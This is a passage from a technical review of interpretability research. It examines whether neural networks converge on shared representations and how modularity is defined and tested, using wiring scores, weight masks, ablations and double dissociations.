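where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. Suppose red, orange and blue each appear in 10% of scenes. If red and orange appear together in 4%, their value is log 4, or about 1.4. If blue and orange appear together in only 0.5%, theirs is log 0.5, or about −0.7. When every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, these probabilities are the same for pictures and words, so a vision network and a language network arrive at the same dot products. Huh and colleagues acknowledge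 that real observations don't match up so neatly. For example, it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech".

Huh and colleagues' main evidence came from two comparisons. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks in a standard collection also agreed more with each other about which images are close neighbours. They then gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the captions to language models, and measured what fraction of the ten nearest neighbours the two kinds of model shared. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the vision models. The overlap reached only 0.16, or between one and two neighbours in ten, but chance would give just under 0.01, so the agreement is real. They left open whether the large remaining gap is noise or disagreement.

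### Chance baselines and larger tests

Some of the apparent convergence could come from the measures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that scores for unrelated networks can rise with network size. A simple check is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer go with their images. With m inputs, the average neighbour overlap after shuffling is k/(m − 1), however large the networks are. For linear CKA, Shi and colleagues give the average as

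√(D₁D₂) / (m − 1),

where D₁ and D₂ are roughly the numbers of dimensions over which the two layers' activations spread. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers score about 0.1 if each spreads over 100 dimensions and about 0.5 if each spreads over 500. Depth makes this worse, because researchers usually report the best score among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

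Gröger and colleagues recomputed the best score after many shuffles and rescaled the real score so that zero fell at roughly the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this lowered the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise links performance to similarity only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap.

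In "From Plato to Aristotle", Shi and colleagues argue that this correction can remove a real trend. The chance level of a best score depends on the layers with the most spread-out activations, which may not be the layers that match best. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, though with only three sizes. In the Pythia family it made little difference. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best pair, and prepared the activations as the original study had, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families they tested. With a simpler normalisation, the trends for the BLOOMZ family at mid depth reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. A trend that such a routine choice can reverse is poor evidence for or against convergence.

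In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also questioned the neighbour evidence. When they enlarged the pool of possible neighbours from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of vision models or pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. In a small pool, both models may pick the same neighbour for a photo of a car because it is the only other car. In a large pool, the vision model picks a car in the same pose, while the language model picks a caption about the same make. They also repeated the original test with 55 language models. Among recent models, those with better scores on reasoning tests no longer agreed more closely with vision models, although the old trend partly continued on two tests of ordinary language prediction.

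A larger pool is a stricter test when k is fixed, but this doesn't explain why some pairs of models lost much more overlap than others. When Shi and colleagues enlarged a pool from 256 to 16,384 captioned images, overlap hardly changed between Pythia models that differed only in seed, fell moderately between vision models, and fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 between vision and language models. Networks with the same data, objective and architecture therefore share fine distinctions, while networks that have little in common except that their data describe the same world share mainly broad categories. Captions leave out much of what a photograph contains, which must account for some of the difference. But longer captions improved agreement in Koepke's tests only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail is unlikely to be the whole reason.

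The agreement on broad categories doesn't show what causes it either. Koepke and colleagues remark that overlapping internet data would produce it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but rejects the Platonic reading, arguing that representations can't converge to a probability distribution over events because such a distribution is not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a detector responds to dogs and, in poor light, to foxes, it might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog or fox" and always be right. Finding a second detector with the same responses wouldn't show which interpretation is correct.

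### Regularities in the data

A pattern common in the training data will help almost any network that has to predict those data. Huh and colleagues, for example, learned one set of colour representations from the co-occurrence of colours in small photographs and took others from language models. All of them arranged the colours roughly the way people perceive them.

Evidence from language models also points to the data as a cause. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five seeds per size. At each saved training step, it measured how much the seeds' next-token probabilities differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are two models' probabilities for each token. Agreement between seeds rose, fell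 and rose again during training.

| Training steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models are doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Hardly changes | Giving every token about the same probability |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | Learning how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | Starting to use context |
| After 2,000 | Rises slowly, mainly in larger models | Forming induction heads and using more context |

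The models' predictions improved throughout, even while the seeds were moving apart. This is possible because two models can both become more accurate while their remaining errors grow more different. Suppose the next word is equally likely to be "tea" or "coffee", and two models first give 25% each to "tea", "coffee", "milk" and "water". Later, one gives 60% to "tea" and 30% to "coffee", the other does the reverse, and both give 5% to each of the other words. Each model's average error has fallen from 2 bits to about 1.2, but the divergence between them has risen from 0 to 0.3 bits.

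The seeds agreed best on frequent tokens and on function words such as determiners and pronouns. They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. They ended further apart on rare tokens than they had begun. A regression that considered frequency and part of speech together supported both findings. We would expect this if the data drive convergence, since every run sees far more examples of common words. But the smallest models trained on the same text and overall ended about as far apart as they started, so the data weren't enough for convergence. The faster reconvergence of larger models fits step 3 of Huh's argument.

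Fehlauer and colleagues compared the seeds' predictions, so their results don't show whether the seeds share features. Induction heads form at about the time the seeds reconverge, but nobody removed the heads to see whether the seeds would still reconverge, so we don't yet know whether the heads cause it.

To isolate the effect of the data, a researcher needs to change one regularity and keep everything else fixed. Biderman and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind by Qin and colleagues (2024), who varied the syntactic complexity of the training data and found that the data determined whether models learned hierarchical rules or relied on surface shortcuts. The equivalent for a quote detector would be to train the same network on code without quoted strings.

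### The demands of the task

Two networks may also share a feature because their tasks require it. The comparison of 78 vision models fits this explanation, but those models also differed in architecture and training data. A control would be to train networks on the same data with different objectives.

Shi and colleagues did this in an artificial world of 256 inputs. They gave pairs of learners examples of which inputs tend to occur together, and the two learners in each pair minimised different losses. With up to about 270 million examples, none of the 96 pairs agreed completely on the order of the distances among eight test inputs. With 17 billion examples, 94 pairs did. The distances themselves still differed, and more data did not close the gap. In this world, the data determine the order of the distances, and the objective affects their sizes. Ordinary trained networks don't meet the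 theory's assumptions, and several of its predictions failed when Shi and colleagues tested them on such networks.

### Architecture and optimiser

A task usually has many solutions, and the training procedure affects which one a network reaches. Suppose a network multiplies its input by m to get a feature, then multiplies the feature by w to get its output, and the data require mw = 4. The solutions m = w = 2 and m = 4, w = 1 fit the data equally well. Gradient descent in very small steps leaves m² − w² unchanged, so a run that starts with a difference of 0 reaches the first solution and a run that starts with 15 reaches the second. Weight decay penalises m² + w², which is 8 for the first solution and 17 for the second, so it favours the first whatever the starting point. In a network with many features, runs without weight decay can stretch each feature by a different amount. These runs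 compute the same outputs but represent the inputs at different distances from one another.

Shi and colleagues tested this with linear autoencoders, which compress an input and reconstruct it using only matrix multiplication. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs met a strict CKA criterion at any finite sample size they tried. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably when trained on at least 4,096 examples. In image classifiers trained on 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of runs with weight decay agreed on distances. But contrary to their prediction, all 96 pairs without it agreed on nearest neighbours, so starting weights may matter less in realistic networks than the theory suggests.

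Weight decay also made attention heads more stable across runs in the study of 1,210 small transformers. The same explanation doesn't account for this result, because the study compared attention patterns, which don't change when two sets of weights are rescaled in ways that cancel out.

Researchers can also keep the data fixed and change the architecture. Replacing Pythia with Mamba lowered the average match between SAE features barely more than changing the random seed did. Biases specific to transformers therefore explain little of the match, although both models could share other biases, such as those of gradient descent.

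Training can also leave behind features that the finished network doesn't need. Some neurons in image classifiers respond mainly to one class of image, such as one breed of dog. According to Biderman and colleagues, Leavitt and Morcos (2021) found that these class-selective neurons harm performance, and Ranadive and colleagues (2023) later found that they are left over from early training. Their recurrence reflects the path that training takes, so it isn't evidence that classification depends on them. Researchers can check for this by following a feature through training and testing whether preventing it makes the finished network any worse.

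### The measuring tool

Even an untrained network can appear to contain meaningful features. Heap et al. (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. Gerasimov et al. and Biderman et al. both report that automatic methods still produced plausible explanations of those SAEs' features.

A likely reason is that structure in the text survives random processing. Random layers preserve much of the difference between tokens' vectors, so an SAE can find a direction that is active on "the" or on words beginning with "Tro" even in an untrained network. If two random networks both have a direction for the same tokens, its activations will correlate almost perfectly across them, and it would pass the usual test of universality even though neither network has learned anything.

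Most of the near-perfect matches in the earlier comparison of Pythia and Mamba were features for single tokens, which are the features most likely to appear in untrained networks. Some of them may well be useful to the trained models, but the match alone can't show that. The more complex features matched less closely, yet they may be better evidence of shared learning.

The control is to run untrained copies of both networks through the whole procedure, including SAE training, matching and automatic description. Only matches beyond that baseline are evidence that training produced similar features. Ablation also helps, because removing a feature can damage a skill only if the network has that skill.

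The choice of test inputs can similarly mislead researchers. Biderman and colleagues describe work by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) on the language model BERT, in which single neurons and directions appeared to encode simple concepts partly because the datasets used to inspect them were narrow. Two networks inspected on the same narrow dataset could appear to encode the same simple concept when neither does. Testing both on a different kind of text would be a simple check.

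### Shared data, common descent and the value of ten seeds

Two networks can also share features because they learned from the same documents or descend from the same model. If two chatbots are fine-tuned versions of one base model, a feature found in both may have come from the base model, in which case it arose only once. Huh and colleagues note that many systems now build on a small number of pretrained models, and that this alone doesn't show that different pretrained models converge. They also mention that researchers tend to aim for human-like systems and to prefer designs that suit existing hardware, which could make networks more alike than the structure of the world alone would make them.

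A researcher can rule out common descent by training both networks from scratch, and shared documents by using training collections that don't overlap. Two separate samples of English web pages would still share most of their regularities, so any remaining agreement could come from English in general but not from particular pages.

A new seed provides none of these controls. Shi and colleagues describe the conditions of a training run as its data distribution, sample size, model type, objective and training procedure. A typical comparison of seeds keeps all five the same, and usually the documents too.

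This matters when we count runs as evidence. In the invented example, the feature returns with probability 0.9 given a dedicated circuit and 0.6 without one. If ten runs were independent and the feature returned in all of them, the likelihood ratio would be (0.9/0.6)¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and the probability of a dedicated circuit would rise from 50% to 98%. But if the shared text and architecture determine whether the feature returns, it returns either in every run or in none. Ten returns are then exactly as probable as one, so the probability of a dedicated circuit stays at 60%, the same as after a single return.

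Real cases lie between these extremes. The bracket transformers had the same data and architecture, but one seed produced a different circuit, so starting weights and data order sometimes matter. Training with many seeds is the right way to find out how often. As Biderman and colleagues put it, researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds are treating the details of each seed as noise. When a feature recurs despite this noise, we still don't know which of the fixed conditions produced it.

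In the example, a second run under conditions different enough to count as independent would raise the probability from 60% to 69%. Nine extra seeds would raise it by less if the shared conditions determine the outcome.

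## What a module is and how structure is tested for it

Step 3 of the argument from recurrence holds that a circuit is a module, meaning that it is dedicated to one job and separable, so removing it would have little effect on the network's other jobs. But philosophers and psychologists were arguing about modules long before anyone looked for them in trained networks, and the word now covers claims of very different strength.

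### Fodor's modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the classic account of modules in human perception and language in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He listed properties that a module has to some interesting degree, without strictly defining the term. A module works quickly and automatically. Other parts of the mind receive its output but have little access to its intermediate steps. It has its own neural machinery, which breaks down in characteristic ways and develops in a characteristic order.

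Two further marks matter most for networks. A system is domain-specific if it handles only one kind of subject matter, such as faces or speech. It is informationally encapsulated if it can't use most of the information held elsewhere in the mind. The standard example of encapsulation is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. People who have measured the lines still see one as longer, so knowing that the lines are equal evidently doesn't affect the part of vision that estimates length. Fodor considered encapsulation close to the essence of modularity.

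*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) draws on Fodor's account of modularity and a later refinement of it to set criteria for modules in artificial networks. A module should carry out one part of a larger task, operate only on specific kinds of input, and have restricted access to outside information. Damage to it should also leave the other modules working, which Béna and Goodman call separate modifiability.

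Transformers are only partly suited to encapsulation. Within one forward pass, no component can read the output of a later layer, so layer 10 cannot affect a circuit in layer 2. But every component reads the residual stream, which all earlier layers have added to. A circuit in layer 10 is therefore encapsulated only if its weights filter out most of the stream's contents.

### Weaker notions

Most studies of neural networks test for properties weaker than encapsulation, and a part of a network can pass one of these tests but fail a stricter one.

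The weakest notion of a module is selectivity, a stronger response to one kind of input or task than to others. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) tracked attention heads during training and found some at one checkpoint that attended sharply to the previous token. Removing these selective heads did no distinctive damage to the model's performance.

A task is localised if a small set of components performs most of the computation for it. In Pythia-14M, separating the meanings of a word such as "lamb" is fairly well localised in two attention heads. But at least one of them seems to be a general previous-token head rather than one specialised for this task.

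Functional specialisation requires that a part contribute much more to one job than to others, but removing the part can still impair those other jobs. Suppose a model's bracket counter uses the output of its quote detector to skip brackets inside strings. Removing the detector might lower accuracy at closing strings from 99% to 10% and accuracy at counting brackets from 95% to 70%. The detector would then be specialised for closing strings but not separable from bracket counting.

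Step 3 needs separability, which is a weaker notion than Fodor's. A string-closing circuit in the last layer would be separable but not encapsulated if it drew on everything the earlier layers had computed, yet a researcher could remove it without affecting any other job.

A job can also be localised in neurons that aren't selective, so the notions don't form a strict hierarchy. *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity* (2026) reports this pattern in networks trained with an extra penalty that encourages a map-like arrangement of neurons. The paper's explanation is that selectivity scores describe one neuron at a time, while activation patching tests whether a set of neurons is jointly sufficient for a prediction.

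### Recurrence without modules, and modules without recurrence

Whether a circuit returns in new training runs and whether it is separable are different questions, and all four combinations are possible.

| | Separable | Not separable |
|---|---|---|
| Returns in new runs | Two adders with mostly separate weights, in networks trained to do two additions (real) | Previous-token heads in Pythia models (the recurrence is real, the shared use probable) |
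| Does not return | A detector for French quotation marks that appears in one run out of ten and has no other use (hypothetical) | The InceptionV1 neuron for cat faces, car fronts and cat legs (the neuron is real, its absence from retrained copies an assumption) |

The adders come from *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020), which found the same separation on average over ten runs. Previous-token heads appeared in all the Pythia runs that Trott examined. They provide input to the induction circuit and probably also help to separate word meanings, so disabling them to change one of these behaviours would be likely to disturb the other in every run.

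He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) treat whether a function is localised or distributed as a question about implementation, separate from which algorithm a system follows. Two networks could run the same algorithm but differ in how far they keep its parts separate.

### Modules in the wiring

Some tests for modules look only at connections. They treat a network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges, and ask whether the edges are stronger within groups of neurons than between them. The best-known score is the modularity Q of Newman and Girvan (2004):

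Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) δ(cᵢ, cⱼ).

Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between nodes i and j, kᵢ is the total weight of the edges at node i, m is the total weight of all edges, and δ(cᵢ, cⱼ) is 1 if the two nodes are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the weight expected between i and j if edges joined nodes at random but each node kept its total edge weight. Q is therefore the share of edge weight within groups minus the share expected by chance.

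For example, take two triangles joined by one edge, with each triangle as a group. Six of the seven edges lie within a triangle. Each triangle has 7 of the 14 edge ends, so the share of edges expected within groups by chance is (7/14)² + (7/14)², or 1/2. Q is 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. If we reassign one of the two nodes on the joining edge to the other group, Q falls to 0.12. If we put all six nodes in one group, Q is 0.

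A positive Q is weak evidence of modules, because researchers usually search for the grouping that maximizes Q. For example, six nodes in a ring have no natural division, yet cutting the ring into two arcs of three gives a Q of 0.17. Researchers therefore need to compare a network's Q with that of similar graphs whose edges have been shuffled.

A single value of the modularity score Q is hard to interpret. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) links two of GPT-2's 144 attention heads if at least one of three channels between them passes a selection step. An algorithm that searches for high Q found five communities among the 133 heads in the main connected part, with a Q of 0.283. Repeating the search from ten seeds gave similar though not identical groups. All five induction heads were in the same community every time. This is more informative than the score because the algorithm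 used no information about what the heads do. But a community of about 20 to 40 heads is much larger than an induction circuit, so this result is not evidence that the circuit is separable.

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) systematically compared networks with shuffled copies. Their score, n-cut, is the weight of the edges leaving each group divided by the total edge weight at the group's nodes, summed over all groups. For the two triangles it is 1/7 + 1/7, or about 0.29, and lower values mean better-separated groups. They divided each network into 12 groups and compared its n-cut with those of 50 copies with the weights shuffled within each layer. A few very large weights can make almost any graph look clustered, and the shuffled copies control for this because they contain the same weights.

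Small networks without convolutions were often more clusterable than their shuffled copies if they had been trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Pruning, which removes the smallest weights, made these networks more clusterable in absolute terms. Mid-sized convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, were usually no more clusterable than their shuffled copies unless training combined dropout with pruning. Six large image classifiers trained by other researchers were all more clusterable than their shuffled copies.

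*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this work, found that every network trained on pictures of clothing was more clusterable than all 320 of its shuffles, but only one of the ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 was. Five of those ten were less clusterable than all of their shuffles. Even the networks that passed this test were "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

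To find out where clusterability comes from, Filan and colleagues trained networks on pairs of digits placed side by side. In one version, the two digits were the same and the network had to name them. In the other, the digits were chosen independently and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. The second task favors processing the halves separately, and networks trained on it were more clusterable relative to shuffled versions of themselves, but not in absolute terms.

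Wiring scores have another weakness, caused by the symmetries that make neurons hard to match. In a network with ReLU neurons, we can multiply a neuron's bias and all its incoming weights by 10, then divide all its outgoing weights by 10. The network still computes exactly the same function, but the weights in its graph are different, which may change the best grouping of neurons. When Filan and colleagues trained networks to be clusterable, they normalised the weights so that the result would be meaningful.

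### Whether the clusters do anything

A cluster of closely connected neurons might have no particular function. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested this in image classifiers. They grouped neurons by their weights or by correlations between their activations, split each cluster by layer, and compared each piece with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer. A piece was "important" if removing it lowered accuracy more than removing a random set, and "coherent" if its neurons seemed to respond to related things.

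The clusters included more highly important pieces than chance would produce, but the typical piece was not always more important than a random set of neurons. In one large network trained on ImageNet, removing a piece identified from the wiring typically reduced accuracy about one and a half times as much as removing random neurons. In the CIFAR-10 network, it typically reduced accuracy only about half as much as removing random neurons, even though unusually many pieces ranked near the top in importance.

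To test coherence, Hod and colleagues generated an image for each piece, designed to activate all its neurons at once. Such images usually activated real pieces more strongly than random sets, so the neurons in a piece seem to respond to related visual features. But removing a piece didn't concentrate the damage on particular classes more than removing random neurons did, and often the damage was more evenly spread. They recommend their method for finding groups that deserve closer study, but it doesn't identify what a group does. A group can be important and coherent while contributing to every class.

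Xu applied a similar two-stage test to language models with about a billion parameters. For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded how sharply each attention head focused on a single token, then grouped heads that tended to focus sharply on the same texts. Xu then chose a promising group, partly by using labels for the heads' known attention patterns, removed it, and compared the damage with the damage from removing five random sets of heads of the same size.

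Groups in two ordinary models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, passed on both kinds of text that Xu tried, but the evidence is uneven. In one OLMo test, removing five heads raised the loss by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for random sets from the same layer, but the model answered only 1% of the examples correctly before the removal. Xu also used only five control sets, and one result was 36 standard deviations above the controls mainly because they happened to be nearly identical.

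OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Xu sorted the texts by the routes they took, then grouped the heads. The grouping matched the heads' known types better than groupings from randomly sorted texts did, by about three standard deviations. But it failed Xu's test, because removing the chosen group improved the model's predictions. Heads may be active together because they respond to the same input or because their effects cancel out later, so co-activation can only suggest a circuit. Passing the test would show only that a group matters for the inputs tested. To show that the group is separable, a researcher would also need to check that the model can still do other tasks without it.

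### Masks that find the weights for a task

Csordás and colleagues instead looked for modules by function. They argued that clusters of neurons are the wrong unit, because two computations can use the same neurons but different weights. Their method freezes a trained network and learns a mask that switches each weight on or off. Training favours masks that perform well on one subtask and keep few weights, so the remaining weights should be the ones required for that subtask.

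Given a mask for each of two subtasks, one can measure how many weights the masks share. One measure divides the number of shared weights by the number in at least one mask, but it can be low just because one subtask needs more weights. In networks trained both to add and to multiply modulo 100, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. If addition used 100 weights, all of them among multiplication's 380, this measure would be only 0.26. Csordás and colleagues therefore also divided the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller mask, which would give 1 in this case.

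Addition and multiplication shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, which suggests some specialisation. Their independence varied with the architecture. When a feedforward network with the addition mask received a multiplication problem, it tended to add the numbers. An LSTM in the same test tended to give invalid answers, which suggests that its two computations were more intertwined.

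Another experiment tested whether networks reuse a module. The networks received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. A programmer would write one adder and call it twice. The table gives accuracy after masking; guessing would be right about 1% of the time.

| Network | Weights kept | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Only those in the mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
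| Feedforward | All except those | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM | Only those in the mask for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| LSTM | All except those | 2% | 100% |

Both kinds of network had learned addition twice, with mostly separate weights. The LSTM did so even when it received one pair at a time and didn't need to do both sums at once. Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on where inputs and outputs are than on whether the operations are alike. They suggested that reuse is difficult because an ordinary network must use the same weights to route data to a shared part and to transform it.

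These networks specialise without reusing what they have learned, which makes it harder to infer shared structure from a feature that recurs across tasks. Someone who found a feature for "sum" active in both subtasks might conclude that the network uses one adder for both, when it has two and editing one would leave the other unchanged.

In another test, networks learned to recognise digits whose pixels were scrambled differently for each task. Only the first layer needs to change between tasks, yet the networks shared few of the later weights until they ran out of unused ones. The researchers forced more sharing by starting each new mask with a strong bias towards weights already in use.

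Masks also showed that networks can use separate weights for cases that follow the same rule. In the SCAN task, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. A mask trained on commands in which "jump" appeared only on its own removed almost half of the output weights for the jump action, so the full network had evidently learned some combinations individually. In image classifiers, masks trained without one class removed weights that class depended on and did little harm to the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network often labelled aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds.

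The results on image classifiers seem to conflict with those of Hod and colleagues, whose clusters weren't specific to any class. The difference in units could explain this, because a neuron may serve many classes while some of its weights serve only one.

A mask can show that a set of weights is sufficient for a subtask, but this is weaker than showing that the network normally uses them. Researchers can find masks that make an untrained network perform well, so these studies need an untrained control. Inverting the mask is a better test of separability because it shows whether the network can still do the other subtask. The 20% accuracy in the table is another reason for caution, because the feedforward network could still do some of the first sum without the weights that the mask had selected for it.

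### How separate the wiring must be

If modular wiring reliably produced modular function, a high Q would be good evidence of functional modules. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested whether it does by controlling the wiring. They built networks from two halves of 100 neurons each, with dense connections inside each half and a chosen fraction p of the possible connections between them. Each half received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. The task suits two modules well because each half can recognise its own digit and send the other half only that digit's parity.

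For these networks, Q is easy to work out. The share of connections within the halves is 1/(1 + p), and the share expected by chance is 1/2, so

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

This ranges from 0, when every neuron connects to every other, to a maximum of 0.5.

Béna and Goodman compared how strongly each half was linked to its own digit and to the other half's digit. Their specialisation score is the difference between the two links divided by their sum. A half that could identify its own digit 90% of the time and the other 30% of the time would score 0.5. They measured the links in three ways: by retraining a small readout to identify each digit, by counting how many of the weights in a digit's mask lay in each half, and by checking how similar a half's activations stayed when one digit was fixed and the other varied. They made the readout pass through only five neurons because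 a readout from the whole half could identify the digit even if the half's recurrent weights were random.

All three scores rose as the connections became sparser, but mostly when there were very few connections. The readout and correlation scores began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49 (fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction). The mask score rose earlier, but not substantially until Q was around 0.4 (about 1,100 connections). At a Q of 0.35, almost the same as for the two triangles, the halves could have little or no specialisation.

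The result makes sense because training doesn't limit the halves to exchanging the one bit the task requires. If the connections between them can carry more, each half may end up with information about both digits.

Béna and Goodman (2025) used halves of 25 neurons and again found only weak specialisation at Q above 0.4. Specialisation was stronger when the halves saw different kinds of input and weaker when the two digits were correlated. If both halves saw both digits, specialisation depended mainly on size, appearing when a half had too few neurons to recognise both digits alone. Specialisation could also change within a single run of the network, dropping as soon as well-connected halves began to communicate, so a score taken at one moment could mislead.

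These are toy networks with two parts, and Béna and Goodman acknowledge that another measure of wiring might predict function better than Q does. But even one counterexample shows that moderately modular wiring doesn't guarantee modular function. Specialised function also doesn't require separate wiring, since the weights for a subtask could be scattered across the network.

### Networks trained to be modular

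Another approach is to train networks so that modules form, then check what they do. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) suspected that ordinary networks lack modules because their neurons have no location, so training cannot favour short connections over long ones. Their method places neurons in space, penalises long connections more heavily, and swaps neurons during training to shorten the connections that remain.

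Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, extended this to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Their agents moved around small grids to reach either a goal, while avoiding moving obstacles, or the correct one of two keys. The penalty on a connection of weight w is roughly log(1 + d|w|), where d increases with the connection's length. At d = 1, the penalty is 1.39 for two connections of weight 1 but 1.10 for one of weight 2, so it favours a few strong connections over many weak ones. For a connection of weight 1, the penalty rises from 0.69 at d = 1 to 1.39 at d = 3.

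As the researchers strengthened the penalty, the networks separated into parts for different axes of movement. In the obstacle tasks, the parts could become completely disconnected. In the key task, both parts still used the input that identified the correct key, which both needed.

Soligo and colleagues found modules automatically by starting with high-Q groups and merging neighbouring ones if this made them more isolated or closer to a grouping based on correlated activations. They then intervened on each module over 10,000 episodes. Setting all of one module's parameters to −50 reduced forward and backward moves by 83% in one network, and a similar change reduced up and down moves by 95% in another. In a network trained with a weaker penalty, disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%.

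If the module contains the output neurons that select these moves, a fall in them is unsurprising. The more significant result is that disabling a module in the obstacle tasks didn't increase the share of the agent's actions that failed. The rest of the network could still make sensible decisions, which is direct evidence of separability.

When modules emerged, the average reward fell by 11% to 13% in the obstacle tasks and by 0.8% in the key task, although the networks also had at least around 90% fewer parameters. The tasks are unusually easy to divide, since a coordinate on one axis mainly matters for moves along that axis. In the video game Pong, where the paddle moves along only one axis, the same method produced a single module.

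Soligo and colleagues found axis modules consistently, but every run had the same penalty on long connections, so this consistency is weak evidence about ordinary networks. The modules are evidence that separable solutions to these tasks exist and that training can reach them with a suitable inductive bias.

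## What damage to a network shows about modules

Researchers use weight masks and wiring scores to look for modules in an intact network. In a much older method, neuropsychologists study which abilities people lose and which they keep after brain damage. Researchers use the same logic when they ablate part of a network and compare the effects on two tasks, or on two whole domains in a language model. Psychologists have argued about this logic for decades, and most of their objections apply to networks too.

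### From two patients to two modules

In a test, patient KT could read aloud all the regular and invented words but only 47% of the irregular ones. Patient WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Bullinaria (2005) explains in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that psychologists took such cases as evidence for two modules, one that looks up familiar words and one that applies spelling rules.

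In a double dissociation, damage to one part impairs task A but spares B, while damage to another part impairs B but spares A. Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term in 1955, explained why one patient isn't enough to show that two tasks depend on different parts. If damage to the temporal lobes impairs visual discrimination but not touch, vision may simply be easier to disrupt. A second patient with the opposite pattern makes that explanation much less plausible.

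Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, sets out the assumptions that psychologists need to get from such patients to modules. The full argument has five premises:

1. Patient A can do task 1 but not task 2, so A's damage affected something that task 2 needs more than task 1 does.
2. Patient B shows the reverse, so a difference in difficulty can't explain both patients.
3. Damage takes parts away from the system but doesn't add new ones or reorganise the rest.
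4. Both patients had the same architecture before their injuries.
5. Separate modules for the two tasks explain all this better than the alternatives do.

Premise 2 holds only if each patient outperforms the other on one of the tasks, as KT and WB do. Otherwise, the scores could be what psychologists call a resource artefact, a pattern produced by different amounts of damage to one resource that both tasks share. For example, mild damage to that resource might leave one patient with 60% on task 1 and 90% on task 2, while severe damage leaves another with 40% and 10%. The first patient does better on task 2 and the second does better on task 1, but the second is worse than the first at both.

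Premise 4 assumes universality, and neuropsychologists need it because they can't give both lesions to the same person. A network researcher can damage two copies of one network, so the premise is automatically true. But it becomes an assumption again if the lesions are in networks from different training runs. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a small language model from six seeds and tested whether it could recall a code word from earlier in the text. Removing four attention heads in the last two layers cut accuracy from 53% to 27% in one run but had almost no effect in another, which relied on four heads in the first layer. Treating these runs as interchangeable would lead to the wrong conclusion about what the late heads do.

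### Opposite deficits in one reading network

The best-known counterexample concerns deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people make errors of meaning, such as reading "forest" as "tree". Patient CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while patient PW read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. Because each patient was better at the type of word the other found harder, a psychologist might infer separate modules for abstract and concrete words.

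Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, reproduced opposite deficits of this kind in a network with no such modules. The network, which Plaut and Tim Shallice had built earlier, learned to pronounce 40 words by way of their meanings. Its 32 input units, which represented letters in particular positions, connected through 10 hidden units to 98 units for features of meaning, and those connected through another 10 hidden units to 61 units for speech sounds. The meaning and sound layers each had 10 "clean-up" units, which helped the network settle from a rough first pattern into the right one. Concrete words had more active meaning features than abstract words.

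Removing connections from the letter units to the first hidden layer mainly impaired abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units for meaning mainly impaired concrete words. According to Bullinaria, concrete words rely more on the clean-up units because their patterns are richer, and abstract words, whose patterns are sparse, depend more on the direct connections.

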